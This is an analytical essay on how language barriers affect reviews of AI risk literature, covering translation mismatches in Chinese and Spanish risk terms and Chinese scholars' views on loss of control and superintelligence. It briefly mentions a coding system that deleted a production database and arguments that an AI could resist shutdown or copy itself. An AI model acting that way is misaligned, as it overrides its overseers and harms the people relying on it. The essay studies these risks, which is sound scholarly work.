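Prestige is one possible explanation for the pattern in the German trials, since authors who send their most impressive results to prestigious international journals would produce it. Bowker (2025), in *Multilingual Scholarly Publishing and Artificial Intelligence Translation Tools*, links the prestige of these journals to a wider pattern that includes the rewards that pushed Chinese researchers towards English.

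Konno and colleagues suggest that Japanese ecologists publish in Japanese when they want to reach the country's officials and practitioners, or when an international journal would consider the topic too local. Japan also has scientific societies with their own journals, and some research groups may not be able to afford English editing.

Working in English also takes non-native speakers more time. Amano, Ramírez-Castañeda and colleagues (2023), in *The manifold costs of being a non-native English speaker in science*, surveyed 908 environmental scientists of eight nationalities. The table compares respondents who had published only one paper in English, grouped by their country's typical level of English. Extra time is relative to native speakers.

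| | Moderate English | Low English |
|---|---|---|
| Extra time to read a paper in English | 46.6% | 90.8% |
| Extra time to write a paper in English | 50.6% | 29.8% |
| Have had a paper rejected because of its English | 38.1% | 35.9% |

Among native speakers, 14.4% reported such a rejection. The non-native speakers estimated that they would read and write faster in their own languages than native English speakers do in English, so they were not simply slower workers. Later in their careers, they no longer needed extra time to write in English, but they still needed extra time to read it.

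These figures leave out the people most affected, because everyone in the survey had published in English at least once. None of the eight nationalities surveyed was Chinese. Writing in English has probably become easier since then, as chatbots can now polish a draft. In a 2023 survey of 1,600 researchers that Bowker cites, more than half saw help for people whose first language is not English as the clearest benefit of generative AI for research. But someone who has written an essay for Chinese officials about AI still has little reason to produce an English version, however easy that is.

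### Where AI risk fits

For technical questions about AI risk, such as whether a language model deceives its users, the medical evidence is a reasonable guide and suggests that English-only reviews lose little. For questions about how much risk to accept and what governments should do, the rice-field example is a closer comparison, because people writing in different languages may be discussing different problems.

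Neither comparison is exact, because the literature on AI risk consists mostly of arguments. A meta-analysis gives little weight to a small, imprecise trial, but a reviewer who counts how many documents hold a view gives a two-page essay the same weight as a long report. Missing documents are therefore more likely to distort such a count than a medical average.

The number of missing documents hardly matters to someone who wants to know whether loss of control is likely, rather than how many people think so. Even a single untranslated essay would matter if it contained a good argument that is not available in English. The bird flu paper is a better analogy for this than any of the meta-analyses.

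No study appears to have measured the effect of a language restriction on a review of AI risk or AI ethics. Jobin and colleagues (2019), in *Artificial Intelligence: the global landscape of ethics guidelines*, acknowledge that a language bias may have skewed their collection towards English, but they do not estimate the size of this bias. Zhu gives figures for Chinese articles, which correspond to pO, but no English figures from the same method for comparison.

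The closest thing to a measurement is a University of Helsinki master's thesis, *Comparative Analysis in AI Ethics* (Jiang, 2025), which compared 844 articles from a Chinese database with 598 English articles by researchers at EU institutions. Jiang used a language model, GPT-4o-mini, to identify the topics each article discussed, and calibrated the results against 78 hand-labelled articles. The topics included "uncontrollability", meaning AI behaviour beyond human understanding or control, which is close to loss of control.

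This design can estimate a difference like pE − pO, but the two groups differ in region as well as language, and the English group leaves out American and British institutions. It also can't show whether Chinese scholars express different views in Chinese than in their English papers. It doesn't give u either, because the numbers of articles depend on which journals and search terms Jiang chose. CSET's comparison of publication counts with and without a Chinese database is closer to measuring u, but it covers all AI research. Most of that research is technical, so the result could be very different for the much smaller literature on catastrophic risk.

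## Risk terms that do not match across languages

A comparison like Jiang's only works if Chinese and English passages about the same danger get the same label. This is hard when a word in one language has two counterparts in the other, or when an English term has several competing translations. These mismatches can make a search return the wrong documents. They can also lead a reader who has the right document to misunderstand a word without realizing it.

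### One word for safety and security

In *此安全非彼安全* ("Not All *Anquan* Is the Same"), Zhao (2026) of Wuhan University proposed that Chinese computer scientists and engineers stop using *anquan* (安全) for both safety and security. Zhao begins with the UK government's AI Safety Institute, which was announced in November 2023 and renamed the AI Security Institute in February 2025 to emphasise national security and crime. The usual Chinese translation uses *anquan* in both names, so it doesn't show the change.

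Zhao distinguishes safety from security using definitions borrowed from the computer scientists Robin Bloomfield and John Rushby. Safety concerns the harm a system may do to its surroundings, and security concerns the harm its surroundings may do to the system. Safety engineers look for faults, design errors and foreseeable mistakes, while security engineers have to think about an opponent who learns and adapts.

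In one of Zhao's examples, the developers of a self-driving car claim to have a safeguard for every hazardous situation they identified. An attacker who gets past the check on software updates could alter how the car perceives the road. This is a security problem, but it defeats the safety claim. Zhao argues that if the review documents call both matters "*anquan* problems", reviewers may ask only whether the list of hazards is complete and never demand evidence about the update check. The example is hypothetical, and Zhao does not measure how often Chinese reviewers make this mistake.

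Under the proposal, *anquan* would keep the meaning of safety, and security would be translated as *anbao* (安保), a word Chinese speakers already use for the protection of people and institutions. Zhao rejects another candidate, *anfang* (安防), because it suggests burglar alarms and video surveillance. Laws and standards would keep their official names, and authors would add the new term in a note.

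Zhao thinks the strongest objection is that the old usage is already fixed in laws, textbooks and job qualifications, and suggests starting with new papers and courses before the ambiguity becomes more established in forms and databases. Others might object that safety and security are too entangled to separate. Zhao answers that people need two words to describe how one affects the other. For example, English-speaking engineers have a method called "security-informed safety", which translates into Chinese as roughly "*anquan*-informed *anquan*" because *anquan* means both safety and security.

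Under the proposal, authors would not use *anquan* alone for security in titles, abstracts and keywords, which would also help searches. But older documents would keep the old word, so a reviewer would need to search for both terms for many years. Not all Chinese scholars want the split. In *Construction and prospect on the new disciplines*, Wu, Wang and Shi (2026) write in English about "security & safety" as a single subject, which they shorten to "SS".

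The Chinese word *anquan* can mean "safety" or "security", so translators into English have to choose one each time. The English text of TC260's *AI Safety Governance Framework* uses "safety" in its title but "sustainable security" in its first principle, while the Chinese text uses *anquan* in both places. An analyst who counts how often each word appears in the English version is therefore counting a translator's choices.

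The ambiguity can make Chinese and foreign concerns look more alike than they are. In December 2024 DeepSeek, Alibaba, Baidu, Huawei and other companies signed a pledge on *rengong zhineng anquan* (人工智能安全), which foreigners would naturally read as "AI safety". China Media Project's *How China Sees AI Safety* (2025) calls the pledge an example of "imagined convergence" between Chinese and Western views. Readers can also make the opposite mistake of assuming that *anquan* only ever means censorship and cybersecurity. Sheehan and Singer (2025), in *How China Views AI Risks and What to do About Them*, found growing concern about loss of control in the second version of the TC260 framework, issued in September 2025, though the word *anquan* in the framework's title does not indicate this.

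Spanish and German have the same overlap. *Seguridad* and *Sicherheit* each cover both safety and security, and writers who need the distinction add a qualifier, as in *ciberseguridad* or *IT-Sicherheit*, or borrow the English words. French has two words, *sûreté* and *sécurité*, but how they correspond to the English pair depends on the industry. In the nuclear industry, *sûreté* is protection against accidents and *sécurité* includes protection against sabotage. In aviation, *sécurité* is protection against accidents and *sûreté* is protection against hijackers and bombs. A translator who learned the terms in one industry could reverse them in the other. It is also risky to treat the double meaning of *anquan* as a sign of how the Chinese state thinks, since Spanish and German also use one word for both meanings.

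### Definitions of loss of control

"Loss of control" has an obvious Chinese equivalent, *shikong* (失控), which also describes a skidding car or a fit of temper. Its meaning when applied to AI is less clear. The Center for International Security and Strategy (CISS) at Tsinghua University and the Brookings Institution, a US think tank, have held unofficial talks on military AI since 2019. Early on, the participants found that the lack of shared definitions limited how precisely they could understand each other, according to Brookings (2025). Brookings' *Glossary of artificial intelligence terms* explains that they decided to write two parallel glossaries, one by each country's experts. At a meeting in Munich in February 2025, they moved on to risk terms, proposing 20 and exchanging definitions of nine, according to Tsinghua CISS's *Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part I)*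 (2025).

*Glossary Research on Artificial Intelligence Risks (Part II)* (2025), which Tsinghua CISS posted in January 2026, is entirely about loss of control. In it, Li Qiang, a specialist in military law, writes that Chinese literature has no established definition of the term as applied to AI. Li does not describe a search that would support this claim, but had a good reason to look for a definition and in the end had to write one.

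By that definition, an AI system is out of control if it does not operate in line with the goals people intended, or if people cannot effectively supervise it and intervene. The definition is broad because either condition is enough. The first would cover the coding system that deleted a production database and, taken literally, many ordinary malfunctions.

The glossary also quotes Chinese documents that use the word in other ways:

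- In the second TC260 framework, AI might make a sudden leap in intelligence, acquire resources, copy itself, become self-aware and compete with humanity for control. (Chinese papers use "consciousness" in several senses, which complicates the part about self-awareness.)
- The same framework applies *shikong* to knowledge of nuclear, biological and chemical weapons that escapes control because terrorists obtain it with the help of AI. The AI system in this case may be perfectly obedient.
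- A white paper on AI agents describes "behavioural" *shikong*, in which an agent leaves its planned course and causes unpredictable physical effects.

An English-speaking analyst would classify the second of these as misuse. Someone counting mentions of *shikong* in Chinese documents would count it as loss of control, and so overstate the concern in those documents about AI escaping human direction.

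The glossary's English terms can also miss relevant passages. The Chinese text calls for preventing *shikong* risks that threaten human survival and development, but the English translation uses "uncontrolled risks". Searching the translation for "loss of control" would find other passages but miss this sentence, which comes closest to describing existential risk.

Li also suggests borrowing two tests from international law for deciding whether a state controls an armed group. A state has "overall control" if it finances or equips the group and helps organise or plan its operations. "Effective control" is stricter and requires direct orders for the acts in question. Under the second test, a person who sets an AI agent a task and leaves it alone for a day would arguably not have effective control over what it does.

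The missing Chinese definition is weak evidence that Chinese experts have thought less about loss of control, because English has no agreed definition either. In *The Loss of Control Playbook* (2025), Stix and colleagues responded by dividing the idea into three degrees: deviation, bounded loss of control and strict loss of control. They placed 12 scenarios on a graph of severity and persistence, using economic impact as a proxy for both. Li's definition covers all three degrees, while the *International AI Safety Report* uses the term only for something close to strict loss of control.

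### Existential risk and alignment

"Existential risk" is commonly translated into Chinese in at least two ways, one using *cunzai* (存在, "existence"), as in *cunzai fengxian* (存在风险), and the other using *shengcun* (生存, "survival"). The first is closer to the English but hard to search for, because *cunzai* is also the everyday verb for "there is", and most readers take *cunzai fengxian* to mean "there is a risk". Official texts may use neither. The TC260 framework, for example, has a phrase about risks that threaten "the survival and development of humanity", which expresses much of the idea. The word "risk" is also ambiguous, and the philosopher Yang Qingfeng distinguishes three concepts in it.

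Translators can also add the term where the original lacks it. SOAS China Institute's *Existential Risk* (2025) examines the preface of an official Chinese document whose English version calls the survival of human civilisation "an existential issue". The Chinese adjective is *xianshi* (现实), which means only "actual" or "realistic". A researcher counting keywords in the English version would wrongly conclude that the Chinese government had named the concept. Although the word is a mistranslation, it gives roughly the right impression, because the sentence is about whether civilisation can survive.

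English speakers also use "existential risk" loosely. SOAS China Institute's *China's Perception of Existential Risk* (2024) quotes the stated aim of Cambridge's Centre for the Study of Existential Risk. That aim covers both extinction and "civilisational collapse", so it is broader than Bostrom's concept.

Some authors know the term "existential risk" but are reluctant to use it. *What is artificial intelligence's greatest risk?* (Dong, 2025) attributes the emphasis on "existential risks" from "frontier models" to the United States and argues that this vocabulary draws attention to Silicon Valley's systems. A Chinese author who shares this view might discuss the same dangers in other words, so translating the English term would not help a searcher find the article.

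"Alignment", the effort to make AI systems pursue the goals people intend, has a more settled Chinese translation, *duiqi* (对齐), literally "to line up". The wording for "misalignment" is less settled. The Tsinghua glossary uses "objective-function misalignment" to translate Chinese text containing *shipei* (失配), an engineering word for a mismatch that shares no characters with *duiqi*. A search for *duiqi* would therefore miss a passage about the failure that alignment research tries to prevent. Spanish writers use both *alineación* and *alineamiento*, so a search needs at least those two forms.

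### Which words stand near "safety"

Guo and Zhang (2026), in *From Abstract Threats to Institutional Realities*, tried to measure what governments mean by "safety" from the words used near it. They collected official policy texts issued by the European Union, the United States and China from 2023 to 2025, but do not say how many. Their examples include the EU's AI Act, the US Executive Order 14110, which President Trump revoked in January 2025, and China's Global AI Governance Initiative. They analysed the Chinese texts in Chinese, using software that splits sentences into words and a custom dictionary of more than 200 policy terms.

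The program moves a window of 15 words through the text, one word at a time, and records which terms appear in the same window. Common words often share a window by accident, so Guo and Zhang compare the actual overlap with the overlap they would expect if the words were scattered at random. They then put the result on a scale:

score = log[P(x,y) ÷ (P(x) × P(y))] ÷ −log P(x,y)

In normalised pointwise mutual information, P(x) is the share of windows that contain one word, P(y) the share that contain the other, and P(x,y) the share that contain both. A score of 1 means the two words only ever appear together, and 0 means they appear together as often as chance would predict.

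The table lists the word closest to "safety", or to *anquan*, in each set of texts. The expected numbers follow from Guo and Zhang's published scores and counts.

| Texts | Closest word | Score | Windows with that word | Expected to include "safety" | Actually include it |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU | health | 0.52 | 975 | about 213 | 715 |
| US | robustness | 0.38 | 15 | about 2 | 14 |
| China | stability (稳定) | 0.24 | 135 | about 50 | 128 |

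Guo and Zhang conclude that the EU treats AI as a product that must not injure people, the US treats it as a machine that must work reliably, and China treats it as something that must not disturb social order. In their view, the three governments use the same terms to mean different things, which makes coordination very difficult.

The European result is the most solid, although it partly reflects the AI Act's repeated use of the set phrase "health, safety and fundamental rights". The American result is fragile. A single occurrence of a word falls into 15 successive windows, and "robustness" has only 15, so it apparently appears just once in the US texts. "Reliability", which comes second, also has 15 windows.

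In the Chinese texts, "stability" occurs about nine times and scores only slightly higher than "testing" (测评), which scores 0.23. The word can also refer to something other than social order. China's 2023 rules on generative AI require companies to provide a "safe, stable and continuous" service, meaning one that keeps working. If the rules are in the collection, that sentence counts towards the same score. Guo and Zhang's statement that *anquan* is "operationally synonymous with the maintenance of social order" is stronger than these numbers support.

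The mismatch under study also distorts the comparison. In the English texts, Guo and Zhang looked for neighbours of "safety" and treated "security" as a separate word. In the Chinese texts they had to use *anquan*, which covers both and appears in about 37% of all windows. No word can overlap with *anquan* more than 2.7 times as often as chance, so the Chinese scores are bound to be low and are not comparable with the European ones. Combining "safety" and "security" in the English texts would have made a fairer test.

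Even with better counts, the measure could not show what anyone believes. A sentence that calls AI a threat to safety and one that denies it is a threat produce the same overlap. An official might often write about robustness but privately think extinction is likely. Guo and Zhang caution that policy texts describe governance as governments intend it, which may not match how officials apply the rules.

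### One query in three languages

Suppose a reviewer starts with this English query:

`"artificial intelligence" AND ("existential risk" OR "catastrophic risk" OR "loss of control")`

A literal translation into Chinese and Spanish gives:

`人工智能 AND (存在风险 OR 灾难性风险 OR 失控)`

`"inteligencia artificial" AND ("riesgo existencial" OR "riesgo catastrófico" OR "pérdida de control")`

The Chinese version of the search would miss Su and Jia (2025), *跨越核技术类比陷阱* ("Beyond the trap of the nuclear analogy"), which discusses the international security risks of AI and argues against copying the way the world controls nuclear weapons. Its title, abstract and keywords contain none of the three risk terms. Its opening mentions worries about "major risks" (重大风险) from the most advanced AI, where an English author might have written "catastrophic". A looser search for *cunzai* and *fengxian* anywhere in the abstract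 would find the article only because Su and Jia write that the analogy "may contain" (可能存在) misunderstandings.

The query would probably also miss *非国家行为体滥用人工智能及其对国际安全的影响* (Lu, Xiao and colleagues, 2026), a collection of six essays on terrorists and criminals misusing advanced AI. Its title and introduction refer to "misuse" (滥用) and "serious risks" (严重的风险).

The query would also return many irrelevant results. *Shikong* is part of the Chinese term for thermal runaway (热失控), the overheating that sets batteries on fire, so the results would include papers on using AI to predict battery fires. A search that allows for a grammatical particle between *cunzai* and *fengxian* would return Tsinghua CISS's *中欧人工智能与国际安全二轨对话阶段性报告* (2026), a report on talks between Chinese and European experts, because it mentions "risks present in" AI-enabled weapons. A reviewer might want to keep that report because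 it also discusses the accidental escalation of conflicts, but the search would have matched it only by coincidence.

Adding "AI safety" (人工智能安全) to the search would find Su and Jia, whose abstract uses the phrase in its last sentence. It would still not match the title or introduction of the essays on terrorism. It would also return CAICT's *人工智能风险治理报告* (2024), a guide to managing AI risks in industry by a Chinese government research institute, along with many documents on data protection and the control of online content. The reviewer would have to read far more records for each one she kept.

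Many authors writing in Spanish use the plural *riesgos existenciales*, which a search for the exact singular phrase *riesgo existencial* will not match. Some databases handle English plurals automatically but may not do the same for Spanish, where the adjective changes too. Authors may also prefer *amenaza existencial* ("existential threat") or *extinción humana* ("human extinction"). The title of the review by Bas Graells and colleagues refers only to "risks associated with" AI, so a title search for any of these three phrases would miss the Spanish review that most clearly belongs in the results.

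Spanish searches also return different unwanted results. *Riesgo catastrófico* is an insurance term for floods and earthquakes, which companies now use AI to model. *Pérdida de control* appears in articles on privacy, because European data protection law refers to people's loss of control over their personal data. English "loss of control" has that meaning too, so translation does not cause this part of the problem. Adding *seguridad* on its own would return work on AI in policing (*seguridad pública*) and welfare (*seguridad social*).

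Reviewers who search for keywords in policy documents, as Wasil and Durgin did, face similar problems. A poorly translated search term is also worse than a smaller sample, because it does not miss texts at random. The Chinese authors most likely to write a literal equivalent of "existential risk" are those who have read the English literature. Searching for that phrase therefore favors scholars who think much like English-speaking ones, and a reviewer who finds only their work could easily conclude that Chinese scholars in general think this way.

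### When specialists borrow the English terms

Mismatches may matter much less to people who build AI systems, because they often learned the English terms first. *Duiqi* entered Chinese as a translation of "alignment", and a machine-learning researcher who reads it will think of the same techniques as an English-speaking colleague. Many of these researchers also publish in English, like the Peking University team that wrote the alignment survey in the AI Risk Repository. Zhao thinks the double meaning of *anquan* does real damage, but accepts that Chinese researchers know the difference between safety and security, and that within a single field context can often show which is meant.

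Zhao's first rule for authors is to put the English word in brackets when they first use the Chinese one. A search for the English term may then find the Chinese text directly, and readers can see which sense the author meant. For similar reasons, Zhao's own article has a complete English version after the Chinese one, for indexing services and foreign readers.

This argument works well for technical papers but much less well for policy. Officials and security scholars write for readers who may know no English, and they have to use the terms in their country's laws, where *anquan* is the fixed term. The participants in the Tsinghua and Brookings talks were also specialists, and many were used to working across the two languages, but they were still exchanging definitions in 2025, six years after the talks began.

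## What Chinese-language scholars say about extreme AI risk

Scholars writing in Chinese disagree about whether advanced AI could destroy or replace humanity. Several senior computer scientists warn that people could lose control of it, and a few philosophers have written at length about superintelligence, AI that surpasses people at almost everything. Marxist scholars say the danger lies in who owns the machines, and other sceptics deny that a machine can get out of control in any new way. These texts show which positions exist in Chinese, but not how common each one is.

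### Computer scientists on losing control

Huang Tiejun of the Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence wrote an early essay on the subject in 2015, about a "superbrain", a machine that would match or surpass the human brain. According to *What do Chinese scientists think about risks from AI?*, by Karson Elmgren, Huang saw no fundamental obstacle to building one by imitating the brain in hardware or in simulation. Machines can run without rest, cooperate in any number and improve their own design. He predicted that by 2025 people would know whether machines could surpass them. He hoped that a superbrain would be less narrow-minded than humanity and that people would merge into its evolution, but admitted that it was too early to tell whether they would meet "angels or devils". The English-language writer closest to Huang is the American futurist Ray Kurzweil, who also welcomes a merger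 with machines and expects it around 2045. Huang's forecasts for human-level AI have stayed close to 2045.

Six years later, Huang and six co-authors expressed more worry in *针对强人工智能安全风险的技术应对策略* ("Technical Countermeasures for Security Risks of Artificial General Intelligence"; Liu Yuqing, Zhang Yuhuai et al., 2021). They name three sources of danger: people may be unable to interpret the model, its algorithms and hardware may be unreliable, and it may develop an autonomous consciousness that nobody can control. They propose assessing a system by its capabilities, motives and behaviour. They also say that researchers should make the system interpretable and strictly limit its basic values during development, and that those who deploy it should select its motives and give it human values.

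Most of these ideas have English-language counterparts. Elmgren matches the three sources of danger to an earlier Western classification of safety problems: assurance (checking what a system is doing), robustness (keeping it reliable in unexpected conditions) and specification (giving it the right goal). Nick Bostrom's 2014 book *Superintelligence* also uses the term "motivation selection" for methods that shape an AI system's goals.

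Huang has since supported both a pause and faster work on defences. In a 2025 interview he said that people should build a stronger shield rather than blunt a spear because it is too sharp. The image comes from the Chinese word for "contradiction", *maodun* (矛盾), literally "spear-shield". English speakers call a similar position "defensive accelerationism". Huang has also called for investing as much in handling risks as in development, though he doubts this will happen. According to Elmgren, Huang's own academy has not produced much safety research.

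Zhang Bo, who helped set up Tsinghua University's AI research group in 1978, starts from the faults of existing systems. He divides AI into three generations. The first followed explicit rules and was rigid. The second learns from data, but it is hard to explain, hard to control and easily goes wrong in unfamiliar conditions. The third should fix these faults by combining knowledge with data, algorithms and computing power. The American psychologist Gary Marcus has long made a similar case in English.

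Zhang also thinks that intelligence and control are partly incompatible, because a machine needs some freedom and initiative to become intelligent. In 2022 he told a conference that people had expected to lose control of robots only when the robots approached human intelligence, but that "we have already lost control" of quite rudimentary machines. He was talking about how hard it is to steer neural networks, which is a much broader idea of losing control than the one in the *International AI Safety Report*. He is more alarmed about superintelligence, and says that people would lose control of machines more intelligent than themselves and should restrict them.

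Zhang's remedies are conventional. He wants law and public scrutiny to deal with deliberate misuse, and rigorous evaluation and supervision at every stage to prevent accidents. Elmgren compares this to the EU's code of practice and a Californian law, SB 53, which both require developers to plan risk evaluations. Zhang is also chief scientist of RealAI, which sells security for AI systems, so he has a commercial reason to stress such risks.

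Zhou Bowen, who directs the Shanghai AI Laboratory, is best known for the "AI-45° Law", the principle that AI safety should improve as fast as capability. On a graph of safety against capability, progress would then follow a 45-degree line. Neither quantity has a natural unit, so the angle is more a slogan than a measurement. Elmgren points out that METR, an American organisation that evaluates AI models, had published a similar graph shortly before Zhou presented his.

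The paper that sets out the law also proposes a "Causal Ladder of Trustworthy AGI", loosely modelled on the computer scientist Judea Pearl's three levels of causal reasoning. At the first level, training on examples makes a system roughly follow human values. At the second, people can intervene to correct it more precisely. At the third, the system reflects on its own actions and keeps revising its view of what people value. This resembles the American computer scientist Stuart Russell's proposal that AI systems should remain uncertain about human preferences.

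Elmgren questions the ladder's order. It puts machine unlearning, which removes unwanted knowledge from a model, on the lowest level and learning from human feedback on the second, although both often retrain a model to avoid unwanted behaviour. Other entries, such as methods for reading a model's internal workings, are still research goals. However, Zhou's laboratory does some of the best Chinese work on testing AI systems for dangerous capabilities.

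Zeng Yi of the Chinese Academy of Sciences has presented his views on extreme AI risk to both Chinese newspaper readers and foreign specialists. *Rethinking the Redlines Against AI Existential Risks*, by Zeng, Guan and colleagues, is written in English and starts from Bostrom's definition of existential risk. They grade a disaster by the share of humanity it affects, how badly it harms them, and how long recovery takes. An existential disaster scores the maximum on all three. They consider only disasters that AI directly causes, which excludes, for example, a country starting a nuclear war because it fears a rival's AI. They recommend *red lines*, fixed prohibitions on certain actions by AI systems and their developers, because these should still protect people if a system's internal values fail.

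China Daily's *Superintelligence development* (2026) excerpts, in English, an interview Zeng gave to a commentator at *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. He describes superintelligence as a life-like entity with its own consciousness, whose powers could turn a small mismatch with human values into a catastrophe. He thinks training on human feedback will probably not work for it, so ideally it would develop its own empathy and altruism. He also wants developers to slow down and an international institution to coordinate safety.

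The paper and the interview agree on the stakes but differ in emphasis. Consciousness is central to the interview, but the paper's definition of existential risk does not mention it. The paper favours external limits designed on the assumption that the machine cannot be trusted, while the interview focuses more on moral feeling within the machine. Zeng and colleagues present these approaches as complementary, so the difference does not necessarily mean that Zeng changed his mind or adjusted his views to his audience.

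### Philosophers on superintelligence

Zhao Tingyang, a philosopher at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, regards superintelligence as an existential risk. Ding's *The Bostrom of China?* introduced English readers to one of Zhao's essays and linked to a full translation. In the essay, Zhao first discusses nearer worries, such as unemployment and AI weapons, and then sets basic conditions for surviving superintelligence. Energy must be almost unlimited, so that people and machines do not compete for it. Designers must build in a kind of bomb that destroys any system that tries to modify its own program. The world also needs a new politics based on *tianxia* (天下, "all under heaven"), an old Chinese idea of a political order that includes everyone.

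Zhao developed the argument in a 2022 book, *人工智能的神话或悲歌* ("The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence"). The philosopher Xuejian Zhou summarises it for English readers in *The Myth or Elegy of Artificial Intelligence by Tingyang Zhao*. Zhao thinks existing AI is safe in one respect, because it cannot reflect on itself. A machine that could do so might rewrite its own programs and society's rules to suit its interests. If it also invented a universal language as rich as a human one, it could reinterpret every other program in that language. In his view, no existing politics can restrain both capital and power, so a *tianxia* system would use worldwide authority to stop people from taking such risks.

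The fear of competition over resources is familiar from English-language writing, and Bostrom has also discussed a single world authority as an answer to dangerous technology. *Tianxia* is more distinctive, though Zhao would still have to explain how rival states could build such a system in time. If, as he assumes, a machine can rewrite its own program, it might remove the bomb's trigger first. Zhao himself warns, in a comment quoted in the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance's *New Book Release丨Artificial Superintelligence* (2026), that all response strategies "may prove ineffective".

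Yang Qingfeng, a philosopher at Fudan University in Shanghai, thinks the greatest threat from superintelligence is its autonomous logic, not malevolence. In his view, even a system with the right values might pursue a human goal without limit and end civilisation as people know it. This is very close to Nick Bostrom's example of a machine that is told to make paper clips and turns everything into them.

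Yang (2025), in *Catastrophic Risks of Super-Intelligence and Pluralistic Countermeasures*, associates the "existential problem" with philosophy, "ontological risk" with the social sciences and "catastrophic risk" with the natural sciences. An ontological risk concerns what human life fundamentally is. Yang would say this risk had come true if superintelligence changed how people live deeply enough, even if everyone survived. A reviewer who counted every mention of "ontological" or "existential" as a warning of extinction would therefore misread this literature.

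The same article examines several responses and finds problems with most of them:

- "Scientist AI", a design by Yoshua Bengio, would explain the world without acting in it. Many consider it too idealistic, according to Yang.
- "Superalignment" would have people or weaker systems align stronger ones, which faces the paradox of the weak defeating the strong.
- Feeding a model large amounts of synthetic data might make it collapse and so delay superintelligence, but this is controversial.
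- A "Gödel bomb", apparently a device like Zhao's, was a thought experiment that its proposer has abandoned.

Yang proposes instead that a superintelligence should have the principle of treating "humans as ends". It would shut down if people ordered it to, without trying to talk them out of it or copying itself elsewhere. English-speaking researchers call this property *corrigibility*. They have mainly struggled to make a capable system accept and keep such a principle, and Yang's proposal seems to assume that someone has already solved this problem.

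Yang has also argued for contracts between people and machines. In *超级智能* ("Superintelligence"), Yang and Zhou Ying (2024) criticise researchers who treat alignment purely as inserting values or purely as a technical problem. They want an agreement under which people and superintelligence shape and understand each other, and they think people should also consider what happens to the machines. In *Risk Transformation and Ethical Responses in the Age of ASI*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) develop this idea into a dynamic contract that would monitor ethical friction between people and machines, suspend any conflict that arose, and leave the decision to people.

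The closest English-language work may be by the American scholars Peter Salib and Simon Goldstein, who argue that letting AI systems make contracts would give them a reason to keep the peace. Both proposals raise the question of why a much stronger party would keep its word. Yang and colleagues recognise that a state that signs a treaty out of necessity may withdraw once it becomes powerful. They hope a contract based on mutual benefit would last, but a superintelligence might not need anything people could offer.

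### Consciousness as a danger sign

Chinese authors treat consciousness as the point at which a tool becomes a threat more often than English-language authors do. Wang (2023), in *后人类纪文明的到来与 ChatGPT 的终极之问* ("The Arrival of Post-Human Civilisation and the Ultimate Question of ChatGPT"), asks whether an AI system with human-like consciousness and no bodily limits would push people off their "throne". English-language arguments about loss of control usually do not assume that the machine is conscious. Bostrom and Russell, for example, argue that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to resist being switched off, because it cannot achieve the goal once it is off.

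Some sceptics accept the same connection but draw the opposite conclusion. *“强人工智能”将如何改变世界* (2016) ("How 'Strong AI' Will Change the World"), an essay on the website of the magazine *People's Tribune*, argues that existing kinds of machine have neither inner experience nor thoughts that are really about anything. AlphaGo, the program that had just beaten a champion at the board game Go, "learned" only in a metaphorical sense. According to the essay, such machines could get out of control only in the way that aeroplanes, dams or nuclear plants can, and the real danger is that a few people will use the technology to harm others' freedom and dignity.

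If Bostrom and Russell are right, this reply fails, because a machine without experience could still resist people. But much of the apparent disagreement depends on what each author means by consciousness:

| Author | Term | What it seems to mean |
|---|---|---|
| Liu Yuqing and colleagues | consciousness | In one passage, the ability to learn new skills efficiently, as people do; in others, evading human control |
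| Zhang Bo | subjective consciousness (主观意识) | Long-term goals, awareness of its own situation and the ability to plan |
| Zeng Yi | autonomous consciousness, self-awareness | A life-like independence, and also the basis for a morality of its own |
| Zhao Tingyang | self-consciousness | The ability to examine and rewrite its own rules |
| *People's Tribune* essay | subjective experience | What it is like to be someone, which machines lack |

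The entries for Zhang and for Liu Yuqing and colleagues follow Elmgren's interpretation. Under that interpretation, Zhang's warning about "subjective consciousness" is an ordinary warning about a capable system with plans of its own. A reader who took the phrase literally might wrongly conclude that he worries only about machines with feelings.

The choice of word could also affect policy. There is no accepted test for inner experience, so an official who planned to act once a machine became conscious would not know when that had happened. Laboratories can test whether a model recognises that it is in an evaluation or tries to avoid shutdown, and most of the meanings in the table could be tested in similar ways.

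In *从单智慧体社会到多智慧体社会* ("From a Homo-intelligence Society to a Hetero-intelligence Society"), Wang Xiaoyang and Ma Xun of Xiamen University argue that a machine could in principle be conscious if consciousness depends on what a system does rather than what it is made of. They use evolutionary theory and game theory to argue that people and such machines could live in harmony.

### Knowledge that can cause ruin

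The most developed argument comes from a historian of science who is concerned with much more than AI. Liu Yidong (2020), in *科技重大风险与人类安全危机* ("Major Risks of Science and Technology and the Crisis of Human Security"), studies *zhihui zhishi* (致毁知识), literally "knowledge that leads to ruin". The term covers the core principles and techniques behind anything that could cause a devastating disaster, such as nuclear fission or gene editing. Liu introduced it in 1999 and builds the argument on four assumptions:

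1. The benefits of the most powerful technologies cannot cancel out their harms. Nuclear medicine, however good, does not make up for a nuclear war.
2. Scientific knowledge is irreversible. People can destroy weapons, but not the knowledge of how to make them.
3. People tend to apply whatever they know, and the most destructive knowledge most of all, because each country fears falling behind.
4. Research feeds on itself and never reaches a natural end.

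Liu concludes that, under the dominant model of development in rich countries, ruinous knowledge grows along with useful knowledge, so the danger accumulates until disaster becomes certain.

That last step also assumes that defences cannot keep up with the risk. If the chance of disaster stayed at 1% a year, humanity would have about a 37% chance of surviving a century (0.99 to the power of 100), and its chance of surviving longer would keep falling towards zero. But if better defences cut the yearly chance by a tenth each year, the total risk would never exceed about 10%. So Liu has to justify the assumption, and tries to do so in much of the article by listing ten gaps in the defences.

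One gap is that ethics rules and laws differ between countries. An American team went to Mexico to create a baby with DNA from three people because the United States prohibited the technique. Another gap is that a ban on a line of research works only early on, before anyone can tell that the research is dangerous. Liu also proposes a "law" that people with less ability cannot detect dangers created by people with more, just as drug testers in sport struggle to catch the most advanced doping. AI safety researchers face the same problem when they try to supervise a system more capable than themselves.

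Liu proposes severe remedies. Scientists would need a licence to work on synthetic biology, gene editing or "strong AI", and anyone who broke the rules would lose it for life. Every publication in a high-risk field would carry a code proving that its author had a licence, and anything without a valid code would be deleted. One set of laws would apply worldwide. Given the present uncertainty, Liu would also slow down or pause the most dangerous research, because an unnecessary pause would delay progress by a few decades, while misplaced optimism might take away humanity's last chance to correct the mistake.

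Liu calls Bostrom's work on defining and classifying existential risks excellent, but criticises a 2017 report by Bostrom's team for recommending more international cooperation without questioning the Western model of development. Liu also rejects a description of global catastrophes as severe but improbable, which is attributed to Seth Baum and other American researchers.

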